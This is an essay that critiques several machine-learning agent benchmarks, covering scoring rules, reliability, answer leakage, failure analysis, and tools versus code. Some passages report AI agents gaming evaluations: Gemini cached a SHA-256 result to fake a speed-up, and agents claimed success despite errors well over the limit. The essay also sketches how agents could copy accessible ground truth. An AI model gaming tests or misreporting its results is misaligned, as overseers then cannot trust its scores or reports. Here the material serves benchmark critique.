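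Even an official public percentile depends on which test rows Kaggle uses. On the project page *Predict Calorie Expenditure Challenge*, one entrant in the calorie competition reports that cross-validation scores varied a lot from fold to fold, apparently because of outliers that made up less than 1% of the training data. The public leaderboard used only 20% of the test data, so the entrant relied on cross-validation instead and rose more than 600 places when Kaggle revealed the private ranking. This is only one person's account, but ML-Tool-Bench's sample for the same competition would have fewer than about 20 such outliers among its 2,000 test rows, so chance could easily affect scores there too.

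### Success as a gain over starter code

The MLToolBench diagnostic suite doesn't use a leaderboard. Each task comes with starter code that already produces a solution, and the agent has to improve on its score. If *b* is the starter score and *m* is the agent's score, a valid submission succeeds when

gain > max(0.10 × |b|, 0.01)

The gain is m − b for a metric where higher is better, such as accuracy, and b − m for an error, where lower is better. If the starter code has an accuracy of 0.60, the agent needs a gain of more than 0.06, so its accuracy must be above 0.66. If the starter code has a root-mean-square error of 20, the agent must get the error below 18.

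Yu and colleagues adapted this rule from MLAgentBench, which requires a 10% improvement relative to the starter score. Dividing by the starter score doesn't work when it is 0, and gives the wrong sign when it is negative, as it can be for some metrics. Using the absolute value of *b* fixes the sign. The minimum gain of 0.01 stops an agent from succeeding with a negligible improvement on a score near 0. For starter scores of 0.1 or more, the rule gives the same results as MLAgentBench's, and for smaller positive scores it is stricter.

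Whether an agent succeeds can depend on the units. Suppose starter code predicts house prices with an error of $50,000 and an agent reduces this by 15%, to $42,500. If the error is measured in dollars, the agent succeeds because the reduction of 7,500 is more than the required 5,000. If the error is measured in millions of dollars, the agent fails with the same predictions because the reduction from 0.05 to 0.0425 is only 0.0075, below the minimum of 0.01.

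The choice between accuracy and error rate has a larger effect. An agent that raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85 fails, because it gains 0.05 and needs more than 0.08. If the task measures error rate instead, the same agent reduces it from 0.20 to 0.15 and succeeds, because it needs a gain of only 0.02.

Some starter scores would make success impossible. With a starter accuracy of 0.92, the agent would need an accuracy above 1.01. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on the metric's scale, and they checked that no task in the suite has an impossible threshold. That check doesn't make the thresholds equally difficult. A starter accuracy of 0.90 requires an accuracy above 0.99, which is possible in principle but may be unattainable on real data.

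In the same paper, Yu and colleagues used a rule without this problem to select training examples from another model's runs. They ran the starter code with ten random seeds and required an improvement of more than one standard deviation. Changing the units from dollars to millions of dollars changes the gain and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the result stays the same. One standard deviation would be too low a threshold for a benchmark, because rerunning the starter code unchanged would pass about one time in six if its scores followed a normal distribution. Three or four standard deviations would work better, though tiny gains would still pass on a task where the starter code's score hardly varies.

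The suite's overall success rate is easier to interpret than ML-Tool-Bench's median because one extra success can't move it from 0 to 40. Agents get ten runs on each of 25 tasks that resemble the training tasks, so each success adds 0.4 percentage points. The rate still mixes reliability with quality, since failed runs and weak solutions both count as 0. It also counts a solution barely above the threshold as much as an excellent one.

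### One success or three in a row

PHMForge measures reliability separately, at least for its battery tasks. Pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single run, and pass-all-3 is the share it solves in all three of three runs. Li and colleagues report both for Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 battery scenarios. They tested one version of the agent that answered from retrieved text (maintenance manuals and reports on each battery's measurements) and another that used the 17 battery tools. They worded each request both informally ("Battery 5") and with the exact identifier ("B0005").

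| Agent's source of information | Wording | Pass@1 | Pass-all-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Informal | 48.6% | 37.5% |
| Retrieved text | Exact | 73.6% | 66.7% |
| Battery tools | Informal | 80.6% | 79.2% |
| Battery tools | Exact | 91.7% | 91.7% |

The two measures are almost identical when the agent has tools. With exact identifiers, it solved 22 scenarios in all three runs and failed the other two every time. This consistency is weak evidence of reliability because the runs were nearly copies of one another. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to 0, and they note that the remaining variation comes only from the model provider's system. In τ-bench, by contrast, a simulated customer can phrase things differently each time, and GPT-4o's success rate fell by more than half when all eight attempts had to succeed.

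Near-identical runs also add little statistical evidence. With informal wording and tools, the 95% confidence interval for pass@1 is 69.8% to 88.2%, calculated as if the 72 runs were independent. The interval for pass-all-3, based on the 24 scenarios, is 59.1% to 91.2%, which better reflects the uncertainty. Changing the wording seems to test reliability better than repeating runs, since it raised the number of scenarios solved every time from 19 to 22 with tools and from 9 to 16 with retrieved text.

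### Can the agent see the answers?

An agent in ML-Tool-Bench gets a test file without the target column. In PHMForge, by contrast, the agent's tools include `load_ground_truth` and `verify_ground_truth`, which load the correct answers and compare the agent's predictions with them. For tasks that involve predicting how long a machine will last, the agent has to make this comparison, compute its average error and check that the error is within an acceptable range. If it skips the check, the run counts as incomplete even if the predictions are accurate.

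Li and colleagues argue that this enforces good practice, because an engineer shouldn't trust a prediction that nobody has validated. Their argument holds for validation on past cases with known outcomes. But here the agent checks its predictions against the answers for the same cases it has to predict, which an engineer couldn't do for a machine that is still running.

The paper's appendices describe no limit on when an agent may load the answers, so an agent could load them first and copy them into its predictions. The error is acceptable if it is within 20% of a reference value. Taken literally, this would rule out a perfect score, but an agent that knew the answers could add enough error to land in the range. There is no evidence that any agent did this. It would be easy to check, because the logs of tool calls should record whether agents loaded the answers before or after predicting.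 A safer design would have the agent submit its predictions before receiving the error.

The battery tools have stricter limits. The agent can't run its own code, has at most six rounds of tool calls per scenario, and has no dedicated tool for loading the answers. For two of the predictors, Li and colleagues name each saved model after the battery they left out of its training data, so anyone can spot a leak from the file name. But `fetch_cycle_summary` returns a battery's capacity for any range of charge cycles the agent requests, and its description includes no cutoff. A battery counts as worn out when its capacity first falls below 1.4 ampere-hours. An agent asked to predict when this happens from the first 80 cycles might therefore be able to look up the later cycles and find the answer.

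Li and colleagues support the checking requirement by reporting that Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate rose from 81.0% to 99.7% when they removed it. In 31% of cases, agents then claimed success although their errors were three to five times the allowed limit. These false claims should not have counted as completed tasks if the benchmark had compared the predictions with the correct answers itself. This suggests that the score depends partly on what the agent reports about its own accuracy.

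The figures are doubtful. An earlier version of the paper, with 75 scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.0, gives the same increase of 18.7 points, from 68.0% to 86.7%, and the same 31%. No whole number of the current 99 scenarios equals 81.0% or 99.7%. The effects of distractor tools and of having to find the data are also identical in both versions. Most likely, the researchers reused the old differences without repeating the experiments, which would also explain why the completion rates in the data-finding comparison are lower than Opus 4.6's overall result.

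Some of PHMForge's correct answers also come from the same algorithms as its tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge this as a threat to construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They refer readers to the paper's limitations section, but that section doesn't discuss it. Some tasks avoid the problem because their answers were measured, such as when a battery wore out. But one PHMForge tool uses its own thresholds to sort temperature changes into normal aging, rising internal resistance and sudden spikes. If the correct answer to a task came from those thresholds, an agent could pass by calling the tool and repeating its output, while an agent that reached a different but defensible diagnosis would fail. The score would then measure agreement with the tool, and any comparison with agents that don't have the tool would be unfair.

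Expert review offers some protection against bad reference answers. Two experts independently rated 30 of the first 75 scenarios for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer. On seven scenarios, their ratings for at least one criterion differed by two or more points on a four-point scale. The group revised six of these and replaced the other. At the same rate, experts would disagree this much on about ten of the other 45 scenarios, though some of these disagreements would be about realism or difficulty, not the answer. The 24 battery scenarios also had two reviewers, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how well they agreed.

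## Where in the workflow do agents fail?

In ML-Tool-Bench, a run scores 0 whether it never loads its data or stops one call before the submission. The consistency figures from Chittepu and colleagues' main experiment imply that 699 of 1,500 runs failed, but the paper doesn't report how many failed at each stage. It describes one failed run for each of the five methods, all by GPT-4.1-mini on Spaceship Titanic. For the tree searches, the run described is the most promising branch.

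| Method | Tool calls | Where the run stopped | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | Feature engineering | A tool rejected a function written as text, and the run soon ended |
| LATS | 17 | After fitting a model | The search preferred other branches |
| MCTS-Outcome | 18 | Loading the data | The agent's loading calls kept failing |
| MCTS-Shaped | 19 | Splitting the joined table | No visible error: the last printed call succeeded |
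| Hierarchical MCTS | 55 | Separating the training features from the target | The paper gives no details |

The five runs show that a failed run isn't always the agent's fault, but they can't show which failures are common. Counting failures by stage would take little extra work, because the benchmark already has a program that checks each stage.

### Mistakes by the agent and by the search

The clearest mistake by an agent is in the MCTS-Outcome run, where the agent called `read_data` with a name for the result but no file path, although the path was in the task description. The error message named the missing argument, yet the loading calls kept failing. Chittepu and colleagues blame a lack of guidance, since this method gives no reward until the agent has a model or a submission. The scratchpad's call format may also have contributed, because the file path has to go inside a separate `func_kwargs`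 field. The agent in the failed LATS run also made repeated syntax errors when it first tried to load the data.

By contrast, the agent in the MCTS-Shaped run dropped three columns, was told that three others still held categorical values, encoded them and split the table. The harness confirmed that the split was correct, and the printed log ends there. Five more calls could have produced a submission. The search probably ran out of steps, in which case a larger budget might have let the agent finish.

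In the LATS run, the agent recovered from a mistake. It tried to tune LightGBM on the joined table, where the test rows have no target values, and the tool returned the error "Input y contains NaN" (NaN marks a missing value). The agent removed those rows, separated the features from the target again and tuned the model, reaching a cross-validation score of about 0.795. It needed roughly four more calls to make a submission, but the search moved to other branches and did not return to this one.

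The language model that rated this branch gave it 4 after the error, 5 after the agent removed the rows, and 6 after it separated the features. The rating stayed at 6 after the agent fitted a model, even though the rating prompt lists a trained model as one of the two goals. In the successful LATS run, a state with no model also got a 6, but the rating rose to 7 when the agent fitted a model and stayed there when it made predictions.

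The prompt that Chittepu and colleagues print doesn't define a scale or specify how much each stage counts. The written ratings also repeatedly mention syntax errors that the agent had long since corrected. Those errors might matter for grading the agent's work, but a search only has to identify the branch closest to a good submission. I would therefore count this as a failure of the search, even though a language model produced the ratings.

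### A function sent as text

The failed ReAct run is harder to judge. To extract the deck letter from each cabin code, the agent passed `apply_custom_function` a one-line Python function as text and got the error "'str' object is not callable".

It is very likely that no agent can use this tool, though only the code or a trial call could confirm this. Python gives this error when a program tries to call a piece of text as if it were a function. The name of a built-in function, such as `len`, would fail in the same way unless the tool first looked it up in a list of allowed names, and neither the tool's signature nor its description mentions such a list. The agent can also pass stored objects by name, as it does with tables, but none of the 61 listed tools creates a function to store.

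The harness also gave the agent little help. Chittepu and colleagues write that a failed call returns an error message together with the tool's documentation. But the log records the length of each message, and this one has 75 characters, exactly the length of the error plus "Please fix your mistakes." The messages about the missing file path and the missing target values are also too short to include documentation. In these logs, successful calls do return it, though the agent needs it less then. The harness may also supply documentation elsewhere, such as in the list of tools at the start of the run.

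Still, the agent handled the error badly. Its second call passed an empty value in place of the function, so it couldn't have extracted anything. The tool failure only prevented the agent from extracting the deck letter, which a valid submission doesn't need, but the agent's response to it made the whole run fail.

Broken tools also affect comparisons between methods. A tree search can leave a branch where a tool has failed and try another, while ReAct has only one path. A broken tool therefore probably lowers ReAct's performance more, and some of the gap between the methods may reflect faults in the tools. Removing `apply_custom_function` and rerunning ReAct would show how large this effect is. Tools also break in real work, so recovering from errors is worth testing, but a benchmark that tests it should introduce the faults deliberately and record where they are.

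### Runs that reached a submission

Chittepu and colleagues also describe one successful run for each method:

| Method | Tool calls | Models tried | Leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical MCTS | 80 | Random forest, LightGBM, CatBoost | 62.65 |
| LATS | 27 | LightGBM | 58.21 |
| ReAct | 40 | CatBoost | 54.92 |
| MCTS-Shaped | 23 | LightGBM | 33.11 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 42 | CatBoost | 0 |

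The MCTS-Outcome run scored 0 because the agent had filtered out some test rows during feature engineering, so its submission had the wrong shape. (The paper's text gives 32 calls for this run, but its table gives 42.) The agent made the mistake, but the harness could have caught it. When the MCTS-Shaped agent made its predictions, the harness confirmed that they had one column of true-or-false values with none missing, but its message didn't include the number of rows. The harness also accepted a single column, although the task asks for passenger identifiers as well. It presumably matches predictions to passengers by order, which makes a missing row especially damaging. If the MCTS-Outcome run had the same check, adding a row count would have given the agent a chance to fix the file.

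The 80-call run is the only one that tried several kinds of model, which Chittepu and colleagues present as a strength of Hierarchical MCTS. But LATS came within five percentile points of it with one kind of model and a third of the calls. The LATS and MCTS-Shaped runs both used LightGBM and ended up 25 points apart, so the choice of model can't explain that gap. Feature engineering may explain part of it. The LATS agent extracted the deck and side of the ship from the cabin code, combined the spending columns and built features from the passengers' travel groups. Chance probably matters too, since the ReAct run had a slightly higher cross-validation score than the LATS run but a lower percentile.

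It is also not certain why the Hierarchical MCTS agent tried so many models. In one message during the modelling stage, it wrote that it would make predictions with its best random forest and save them, but its tool call tuned a random forest instead. Tool masking could explain this, because the agent couldn't have done what it announced if the harness was hiding the tools for making and saving predictions. Some of the extra modelling may therefore have come from the restrictions on the agent rather than from a plan to compare models.

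### PHMForge's three classes of error

For PHMForge, Li and colleagues sort errors into three classes:

| Class | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Incoherent plans, calls to distractor tools, mistaking one type of task for another |
| Tool invocation | Malformed arguments, values of the wrong type, calls that don't fit the tool's schema |
| Orchestration | Correct calls in the wrong order, calls made before the data they need exist, stopping too early |

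According to the paper, a program assigns the error classes from the logs of tool calls, with no human or language model judging the runs. This is easy for some errors, because the server can reject a malformed call and each scenario has a list of its distractor tools. Wrong order is harder to detect because a task may have several valid orders, and the paper doesn't give its rule for judging order. It is also unclear how a program could recognise an incoherent plan from tool calls alone, or which class a run gets if it contains several errors.

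Li and colleagues conclude that orchestration errors cause most failures, and they cite a 23% rate of wrong sequencing. The paper doesn't make clear which runs this percentage covers, and its meaning depends heavily on that:

- If it covers all the ReAct runs by the six open-weight models, 46% of which failed, wrong sequencing could explain at most about half of the failures.
- If it covers the runs by Claude Opus 4.6, which failed only 19.2% of tasks, some runs with wrong sequencing must have succeeded.
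- If it is a share of the failed runs, wrong sequencing explains less than a quarter of them.

Orchestration also includes stopping early and making calls too soon, so it could still be the largest class. But the paper gives no counts for any of the three classes. The appendix that should support the claim lists only each model's success rate, time, tokens and average number of steps.

Another table in the paper lists the main error that Claude Opus 4.6 made on each type of task. For predicting the remaining life of turbofan engines, this was mixing training and test data, at a rate of 27%. For motor faults it was misjudging severity (31%), and for bearings it was predicting values outside the valid range (15%). These look more like errors in machine learning and engineering than correct tool calls made in the wrong order.

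The results by type of task are more informative. Adding up the ReAct runs of the six open-weight models gives:

| Type of task | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting remaining life | 7 of 30 | 23% |
| Analysing engine health | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Classifying faults | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Comparing costs | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Judging safety and compliance | 15 of 18 | 83% |

Predicting remaining life is the closest of these tasks to a full machine-learning workflow. Agents did worst on it, partly because the error-calculation tool takes predictions as text. Mistral Medium failed at this step because it cut off its 100-number arrays, while Llama 4 Maverick succeeded on some tasks by splitting the arrays.

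In Li and colleagues' scheme, a cut-off array and the text function in ML-Tool-Bench would presumably both be tool-invocation errors, but the agent's share of the blame differs. Llama got around the array problem, so Mistral's failure is partly its own, although passing the predictions by name would have removed the problem for both models. With `apply_custom_function`, there was probably no valid call to find. Before blaming an agent for a rejected call, benchmark designers should check that some other call would have worked in the same state.

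Failures can also come from the task itself. Both Claude models failed the two battery tasks on comparing costs when the requests were worded informally. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to ambiguous requests that leave out the budget. They are still scored as agent failures, although a good engineer might have asked for the budget.

### What happens within long runs

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind PHMForge, studied the process in more detail in *Beyond Final Scores*. They tested seven leading models from mid-2026 on 36 research and engineering tasks. Seven tasks involve developing machine-learning models, 15 improving computer systems, 10 solving puzzles and 4 writing fast code for graphics processors. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs. The full evaluation, which included further experiments on memory and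 harnesses, cost about $100,000 in model use.

The agents wrote their own code in Claude Code and had between 2 and 12 hours per task. They began with a correct but weak solution and tried to improve it. An automatic checker scored each result from 0 to 1, relative to the starting solution and an expert's. The agents also had to save a version after every round of changes, which let the researchers score the intermediate versions and compute three measures:

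- **Solution framing** is based on the best score reached so far, taken across the early, middle and late parts of the run. An agent that reaches 0.6 in the first hour does better than one that reaches 0.6 at the end.
- **Execution** is based on how often a saved version runs and gives correct results, with a deduction for errors in building the code. It leaves out failures caused by the computing environment.
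- **Feedback control** is based on how much of its best score the agent keeps until the end, and how well it recovers when a change makes the solution worse.

Every model scored high on execution, from 0.880 to 0.967, whereas nearly half the runs in ML-Tool-Bench failed to produce a valid submission. The models in *Beyond Final Scores* are much newer, and the agents write code and start with a working solution, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences explains the better results.

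On model-development tasks, agents scored an almost perfect 0.985 for execution but only 0.743 for feedback control, the lowest of the four categories. They could nearly always produce a working model but often failed to keep or recover their best results. On tasks involving code for graphics processors, in contrast, they scored 0.370 for solution framing and 0.924 for feedback control. They struggled to find good solutions but rarely lost them.

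Two models with similar final scores could also behave very differently. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.652:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Scored rounds per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Share of best score reached in the first round | 45% | 84% |
| Rounds with build errors | 0.8% | 17.6% |
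| Credit for recovering from setbacks | 61% | 32% |

Gemini's higher score for feedback control is misleading. It made few scored changes after its first version, so it had few chances to make things worse, and it recovered poorly when it did. When a run has no setbacks, the measure depends only on how much of the best score the agent keeps, so an agent that submits one version and stops gets full marks. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limited exposure to setbacks, which is a good reason to report the number of rounds next to the score.

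The trajectories also showed a case where cheating raised the score. The researchers had each model write down lessons from one task and use them on others. In one lesson, Gemini recommended what it called "semantic mocking". On a task to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that computes a fingerprint of data, Gemini stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. Its best score rose by 0.620, but the function was no faster.

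The lessons were more useful for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had kept only about 80% of its best score on average, the lowest share of the seven models. Its lessons emphasised checking the task's constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes. With them, the number of runs that scored 0 fell from 13 of 57 to none, so many of its failures were evidently avoidable without a better model.

### Testing the cause of a failure

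A trajectory shows what happened before a failure, but finding the cause usually requires changing one part of the setup and rerunning the agent. Li, Yang and colleagues did this for the agent's memory. They stopped runs near the midpoint, let one copy of the agent continue normally, and started another with the same solution but no conversation history, notes or code comments. They compared the next version of the solution each copy saved.

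Memory raised the agent's average score over 32 tasks for six of the seven models, by amounts ranging from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. For Kimi-K2.7-Code, memory lowered the average score by 0.013, although it helped on 17 tasks and hurt on 10. Some agents carried forward a wrong conclusion or kept refining a solution that had little room to improve.

Three of the models were also tested in different harnesses. The best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035, but Kimi's average score rose by 0.055 when it used its maker's harness instead of Claude Code. The harness therefore affected how reliably Kimi found good solutions more than it affected the quality of its best ones.

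In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 revised LongCat's harness over four rounds, based on how the agent behaved on three system-optimisation tasks. It added instructions to save each verified improvement and restore the best version before finishing. It also added a reminder, shown after every five saved versions, to consider a larger change if progress had stalled. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other system-optimisation tasks, but did not clearly improve on other types of task.

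## Do agents do better with purpose-built tools or by writing code?

In ML-Tool-Bench's own comparison, agents did better on ordinary Kaggle tables by writing code than by using purpose-built tools. PHMForge's results favour specialised tools, because Claude failed most of the benchmark's tasks without them. The two results are compatible if tools help mainly when they provide something the agent can't easily write or access itself, such as a trained model, a safety threshold or the data.

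### ML-Tool-Bench's comparison with code

Chittepu and colleagues tested ReAct-Code, an agent that writes a complete solution as a program. The harness runs the program and returns the output or the error, and the agent can revise its code up to ten times. They ran it on the six competitions where they also submitted the tool-calling agents' predictions to Kaggle. ReAct-Code reached a median consistency of 0.9 and a median percentile of 32.51, compared with 0.65 and 20.80 for Hierarchical MCTS.

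It also had the highest percentile on every competition, beating all five tool-calling methods. Brackets show the number of valid runs out of ten.

| Competition | Best tool-calling method | Its percentile | ReAct-Code's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceship Titanic | MCTS-Shaped | 41.69 (6) | 48.08 (10) |
| Beats per minute | MCTS-Shaped | 5.03 (8) | 6.75 (10) |
| Calorie expenditure | Hierarchical MCTS | 16.81 (6) | 24.29 (7) |
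| California housing | Hierarchical MCTS | 24.78 (8) | 29.93 (8) |
| Bank deposits | MCTS-Shaped | 27.65 (10) | 37.48 (8) |
| Bank churn | Hierarchical MCTS | 32.47 (8) | 35.09 (10) |

Failed runs count as 0, so ReAct-Code's lead may come partly from its higher completion rate. But on California housing both methods finished eight runs, and on bank deposits ReAct-Code was almost ten points ahead despite two failures. Its programs evidently made better predictions on at least those two competitions.

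The fairest comparison is between ReAct and ReAct-Code, since neither uses a tree search. ReAct finished 21 of 60 runs with tools, while ReAct-Code finished 53 with code. Tool calls failed far more often here, although the paper argues for tools partly on the grounds that generated code is brittle. The tool-calling agents used GPT-4.1-mini. The appendix with the comparison doesn't name ReAct-Code's model, but it was presumably the same.

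### Why code did better

Chittepu and colleagues give two reasons why an agent might do better by writing code. Code gives the agent the full range of data-processing and modelling functions, while the tools limit its options. The language model may also have seen solutions to Kaggle competitions during training, which would help it write similar programs.

The tool list supports the first reason. The functions that fit models accept only the training data and the number of cross-validation folds, so the agent can't set the number of trees or the learning rate. In the successful ReAct run on Spaceship Titanic, the agent called a tuning tool, which finished in about a second and chose a CatBoost model with 50 trees, compared with CatBoost's default of 1,000. An agent that writes code can try more trees, though they don't always help.

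Code also makes it easy to combine models. Kaggle entrants often average several models' predictions, which takes one line of Python. With the 61 tools, an agent would have to store each model's predictions, join the tables and compute a new column.

However, the length of the chain of tool calls is a more likely cause of ReAct's frequent failures than the limits of the tool set, because a valid submission needs only simple steps. If each of 20 tool calls had a 5% chance of ending the run, only 36% of runs would finish, about the same as ReAct's 35%. ReAct-Code can put the whole workflow in one program and has ten chances to get it right. If each attempt had only a 20% chance of working, 89% of runs would still produce a submission. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows how much the number of attempts could matter. Tool faults such as the broken `apply_custom_function`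 probably also contributed to ReAct's failures.

The second reason is harder to test, but the competition dates help. OpenAI released GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025, and Kaggle ran the calorie, bank-deposit and beats-per-minute competitions later that year, so the model can't have seen solutions to these three. ReAct-Code led the best tool-calling method by 7.5, 9.8 and 1.7 points on them, compared with 6.4, 5.2 and 2.6 on the three older competitions. The lead therefore doesn't seem to come from memory of the exact competitions. The model may still have seen solutions for similar data, since Kaggle generates the data for this series from older public data sets.

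Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the tools are largely sufficient for tabular Kaggle tasks because their methods don't fall too far behind. The tools are enough to produce a submission, but the tree searches did worse than a simple loop that writes code, even though the searches also had stage checks and written feedback.

### Adding tools to code

An agent can also call ready-made functions from its own programs. AutoKaggle, a 2024 system in which several agents write code together, had a library of functions for cleaning data, engineering features and building models. Its developers tested how much of the library the agents needed:

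| Functions available | Valid submissions |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Cleaning | 88% |
| Cleaning and feature engineering | 65% |
| All | 85% |

The cleaning functions helped a lot, but most of the gain disappeared when the feature-engineering functions were added. The latter may have been harder to use correctly, though chance could also explain part of the drop. The library mainly helped agents finish, since the best scores hardly changed.

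This result is mostly of historical interest because the mid-2026 models in *Beyond Final Scores* nearly always wrote code that ran, so there is much less for a library of cleaning functions to fix.

### PHMForge without its tools

For PHMForge, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code without any of the specialised tools, so it had to write its own code. Its completion rate on the 99 tasks fell from 80.8% to 25%.

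The agent may have lost access to its data along with the specialised tools, since these included `load_dataset` and `fetch_cycle_data`. About 55% of the tasks require the agent to find and load data, and the paper doesn't specify whether the agent could still open the files without those tools. If it couldn't, only about 45 tasks would have been feasible, and solving 25 of them would be a respectable result.

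The scoring rules also favour agents with the tools, because an agent that predicts a machine's remaining life must check its predictions against the correct answers. Outside the battery set, 15 tasks require this check, and the tools that load the answers and make the comparison were among those removed. If the agent had no other way to get the answers, it would fail these tasks even if its predictions were accurate.

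Other tasks depend on definitions built into a tool. `assess_safety_risk` takes ratings from 1 to 10 for how severe a failure is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, then classifies the risk as low, medium, high or critical. The usual method multiplies the ratings, so 7, 4 and 5 give 140, but whether 140 counts as medium or high depends on the cut-offs. An agent that writes its own code can multiply the ratings but has to guess the cut-offs. This problem is made worse because some of PHMForge's correct answers come from the same algorithms as its tools.

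The result supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that PHMForge measures how well agents coordinate specialised tools, as opposed to open-ended coding. Their broader claim that such tools are necessary for industrial use doesn't follow, because the experiment may have removed the data, the definitions and the functions together. A better test would give the coding agent the same files and a written list of the thresholds.

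### Reading about the data instead of computing

Li and colleagues also compared the battery tools with retrieved text, as described earlier. With informal wording, the tools led by 32 points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). With exact battery identifiers, the lead shrank to 18 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.07), so much of the difficulty was probably in finding the right text.

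The largest difference was in predicting remaining life. The agent solved all five of these tasks in all three runs with tools, but only one of the five with text. This makes sense because the tasks require a forecast of when a battery's capacity will fall below a threshold, which a report on past measurements doesn't contain. But neither version could run its own code, so the experiment shows only that an agent needs some way to compute, which either tools or code could provide.

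Taken together, the main differences between the two benchmarks are:

| | ML-Tool-Bench | PHMForge |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools contain | Common data and modelling functions | Data loaders, prediction models, thresholds and cost formulas |
| What the coding agent could use | The same files and ordinary Python libraries | Its own code, with unclear access to the data |
| Where correct answers come from | Hidden labels held by Kaggle | Measurements, expert judgements and sometimes the tools' own algorithms |
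| Result | Code ahead by 11.7 percentile points | Tools ahead by 56 percentage points |

In ML-Tool-Bench, an agent that writes code instead of using the tools loses almost nothing, because Python libraries contain the same functions and more. In PHMForge, it may lose access to things it can't replace through coding skill alone. For example, the best battery predictor is a forecasting model fine-tuned on battery data, which an agent could train itself only if it had the data and enough time.

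### What a coding environment adds

Even among agents that write code, it matters whether they can run it themselves. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), from EPFL and Apple, tested this on 29 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They gave every agent the same hardware, including one GPU, and kept the language model and time limit the same within each comparison.

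They first compared two ways of producing a single submission in up to six hours:

- In **Chat**, the model receives the task description and an automatic summary of the data, and replies with a complete program. The harness runs it and returns any error, and the model tries again until it has a valid submission.
- In **Oneshot**, the model works in a folder with the data. It can read and write files, run commands, inspect the data and test parts of its program before the main training run.

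Oneshot did much better with the strong models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and even the smaller Gemma 4 benefited. Brilliantov and colleagues call this by far the largest effect in their study. With GLM 5.2, single Oneshot runs averaged the 55th percentile and won a medal 36.8% of the time. ReAct-Code in ML-Tool-Bench seems closer to Chat, since it also writes whole solutions and revises them after each run. Its results may understate what the same model could do with direct access to the files.

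The size of the effect is slightly uncertain because of faults in MLE-bench. In three of the 29 competitions, the files given to the agent included the test answers or data that revealed them. An agent that can browse the files is more likely to notice the leak. The paper gives no sign that agents won medals this way, and three competitions could change the medal rate by at most about ten percentage points. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired these tasks for their later comparison with other harnesses.

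They then tested three ways of choosing which earlier solution to improve, with 24 hours per run: always the latest, always the best, or one picked by a formula similar to the UCT rule in ML-Tool-Bench's tree searches. They also tested making independent attempts and keeping the best. No strategy was significantly better than the others, and the largest difference was 2.7 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6). By contrast, stage rewards helped GPT-4.1-mini a great deal in ML-Tool-Bench, but the agents here were much stronger and could already run and correct their own code.

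### Malena and its three kinds of tools

The simplest agent in the study did best. Malena, short for "machine learning engineer agent baseline", works in one session for the full 24 hours. The model decides what to try and when to change direction, and the harness only prompts it to continue when it stops early. Besides the basic tools for files and commands, it has three additions:

- The **submission** tools record a file of predictions together with the agent's own validation score.
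- The **system** tool reports the hardware, how much of it is in use and how much time is left.
- The **jobs** tools run commands in the background, so that the agent can keep working while a model trains.

These tools help the agent manage a long experiment, but the agent does all the machine-learning work, such as cleaning tables and fitting models, by writing code.

With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs, between 6.6 and 11.9 percentage points more than the four search methods. All four differences were statistically significant. Brilliantov and colleagues then changed its extra tools and messages:

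| Version | Medal rate (95% interval) | Difference from standard Malena (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.4% (54.8 to 63.9) | |
| Without jobs tools | 62.1% (56.9 to 67.2) | +2.6 points (−4.7 to +10.2) |
| Without system and jobs tools | 50.6% (44.8 to 56.3) | −8.9 points (−15.9 to −1.7) |
| With automatic time reminders | 48.9% (43.1 to 54.0) | −10.6 points (−17.9 to −3.7) |

Removing the jobs tools made no clear difference. That change also lifted a ten-minute limit on ordinary commands, so the agent could still train large models, just not in the background. Removing the system tool as well lowered the medal rate by more than ten points compared with removing the jobs tools alone. Brilliantov and colleagues infer that the agent has trouble tracking time without the system tool.

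That is plausible, but the researchers didn't remove the system tool on its own, so its value to an agent that still has the jobs tools is unknown. The submission tools stayed in place throughout this comparison. Oddly, automatic reminders of the time did as much harm as removing the clock. The researchers suggest that unexpected messages distract the agent.

Brilliantov and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the repeated runs of each competition while keeping the set of competitions fixed. The intervals show how much results might change if the same competitions were run again, but not how well they would carry over to new ones. The paper also makes about two dozen comparisons between versions of Malena, so about one interval would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if none of the changes had any effect.

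More specialised help brought little benefit in further tests on 14 competitions. Eight written guides to common machine-learning strategies changed the average percentile by less than a point. Reminders to use idle hardware lowered it by 7.8 points (interval 1.7 to 13.9). But the medal rate of shorter Oneshot runs rose slightly, from 36.8% to 41.8%, when the researchers added six kinds of help at once, including a tool for finding pretrained models.

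On 30 competitions with GLM 5.2, Malena won medals 62.5% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published harnesses that add more structure. None of the four significantly outperformed Malena with any of the strong models. With Gemma 4, a harness based on tree search had a higher average than Malena, so weaker models may still benefit from more guidance.

The study doesn't test tools like those in ML-Tool-Bench, and most of its competitions involve images, sound or text, so it can't show how an agent with a shell would use `fillna_with_median`. But its results make it less likely that a strong agent needs a fixed workflow or a library of small steps.

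### Where code-writing agents stood in October 2026

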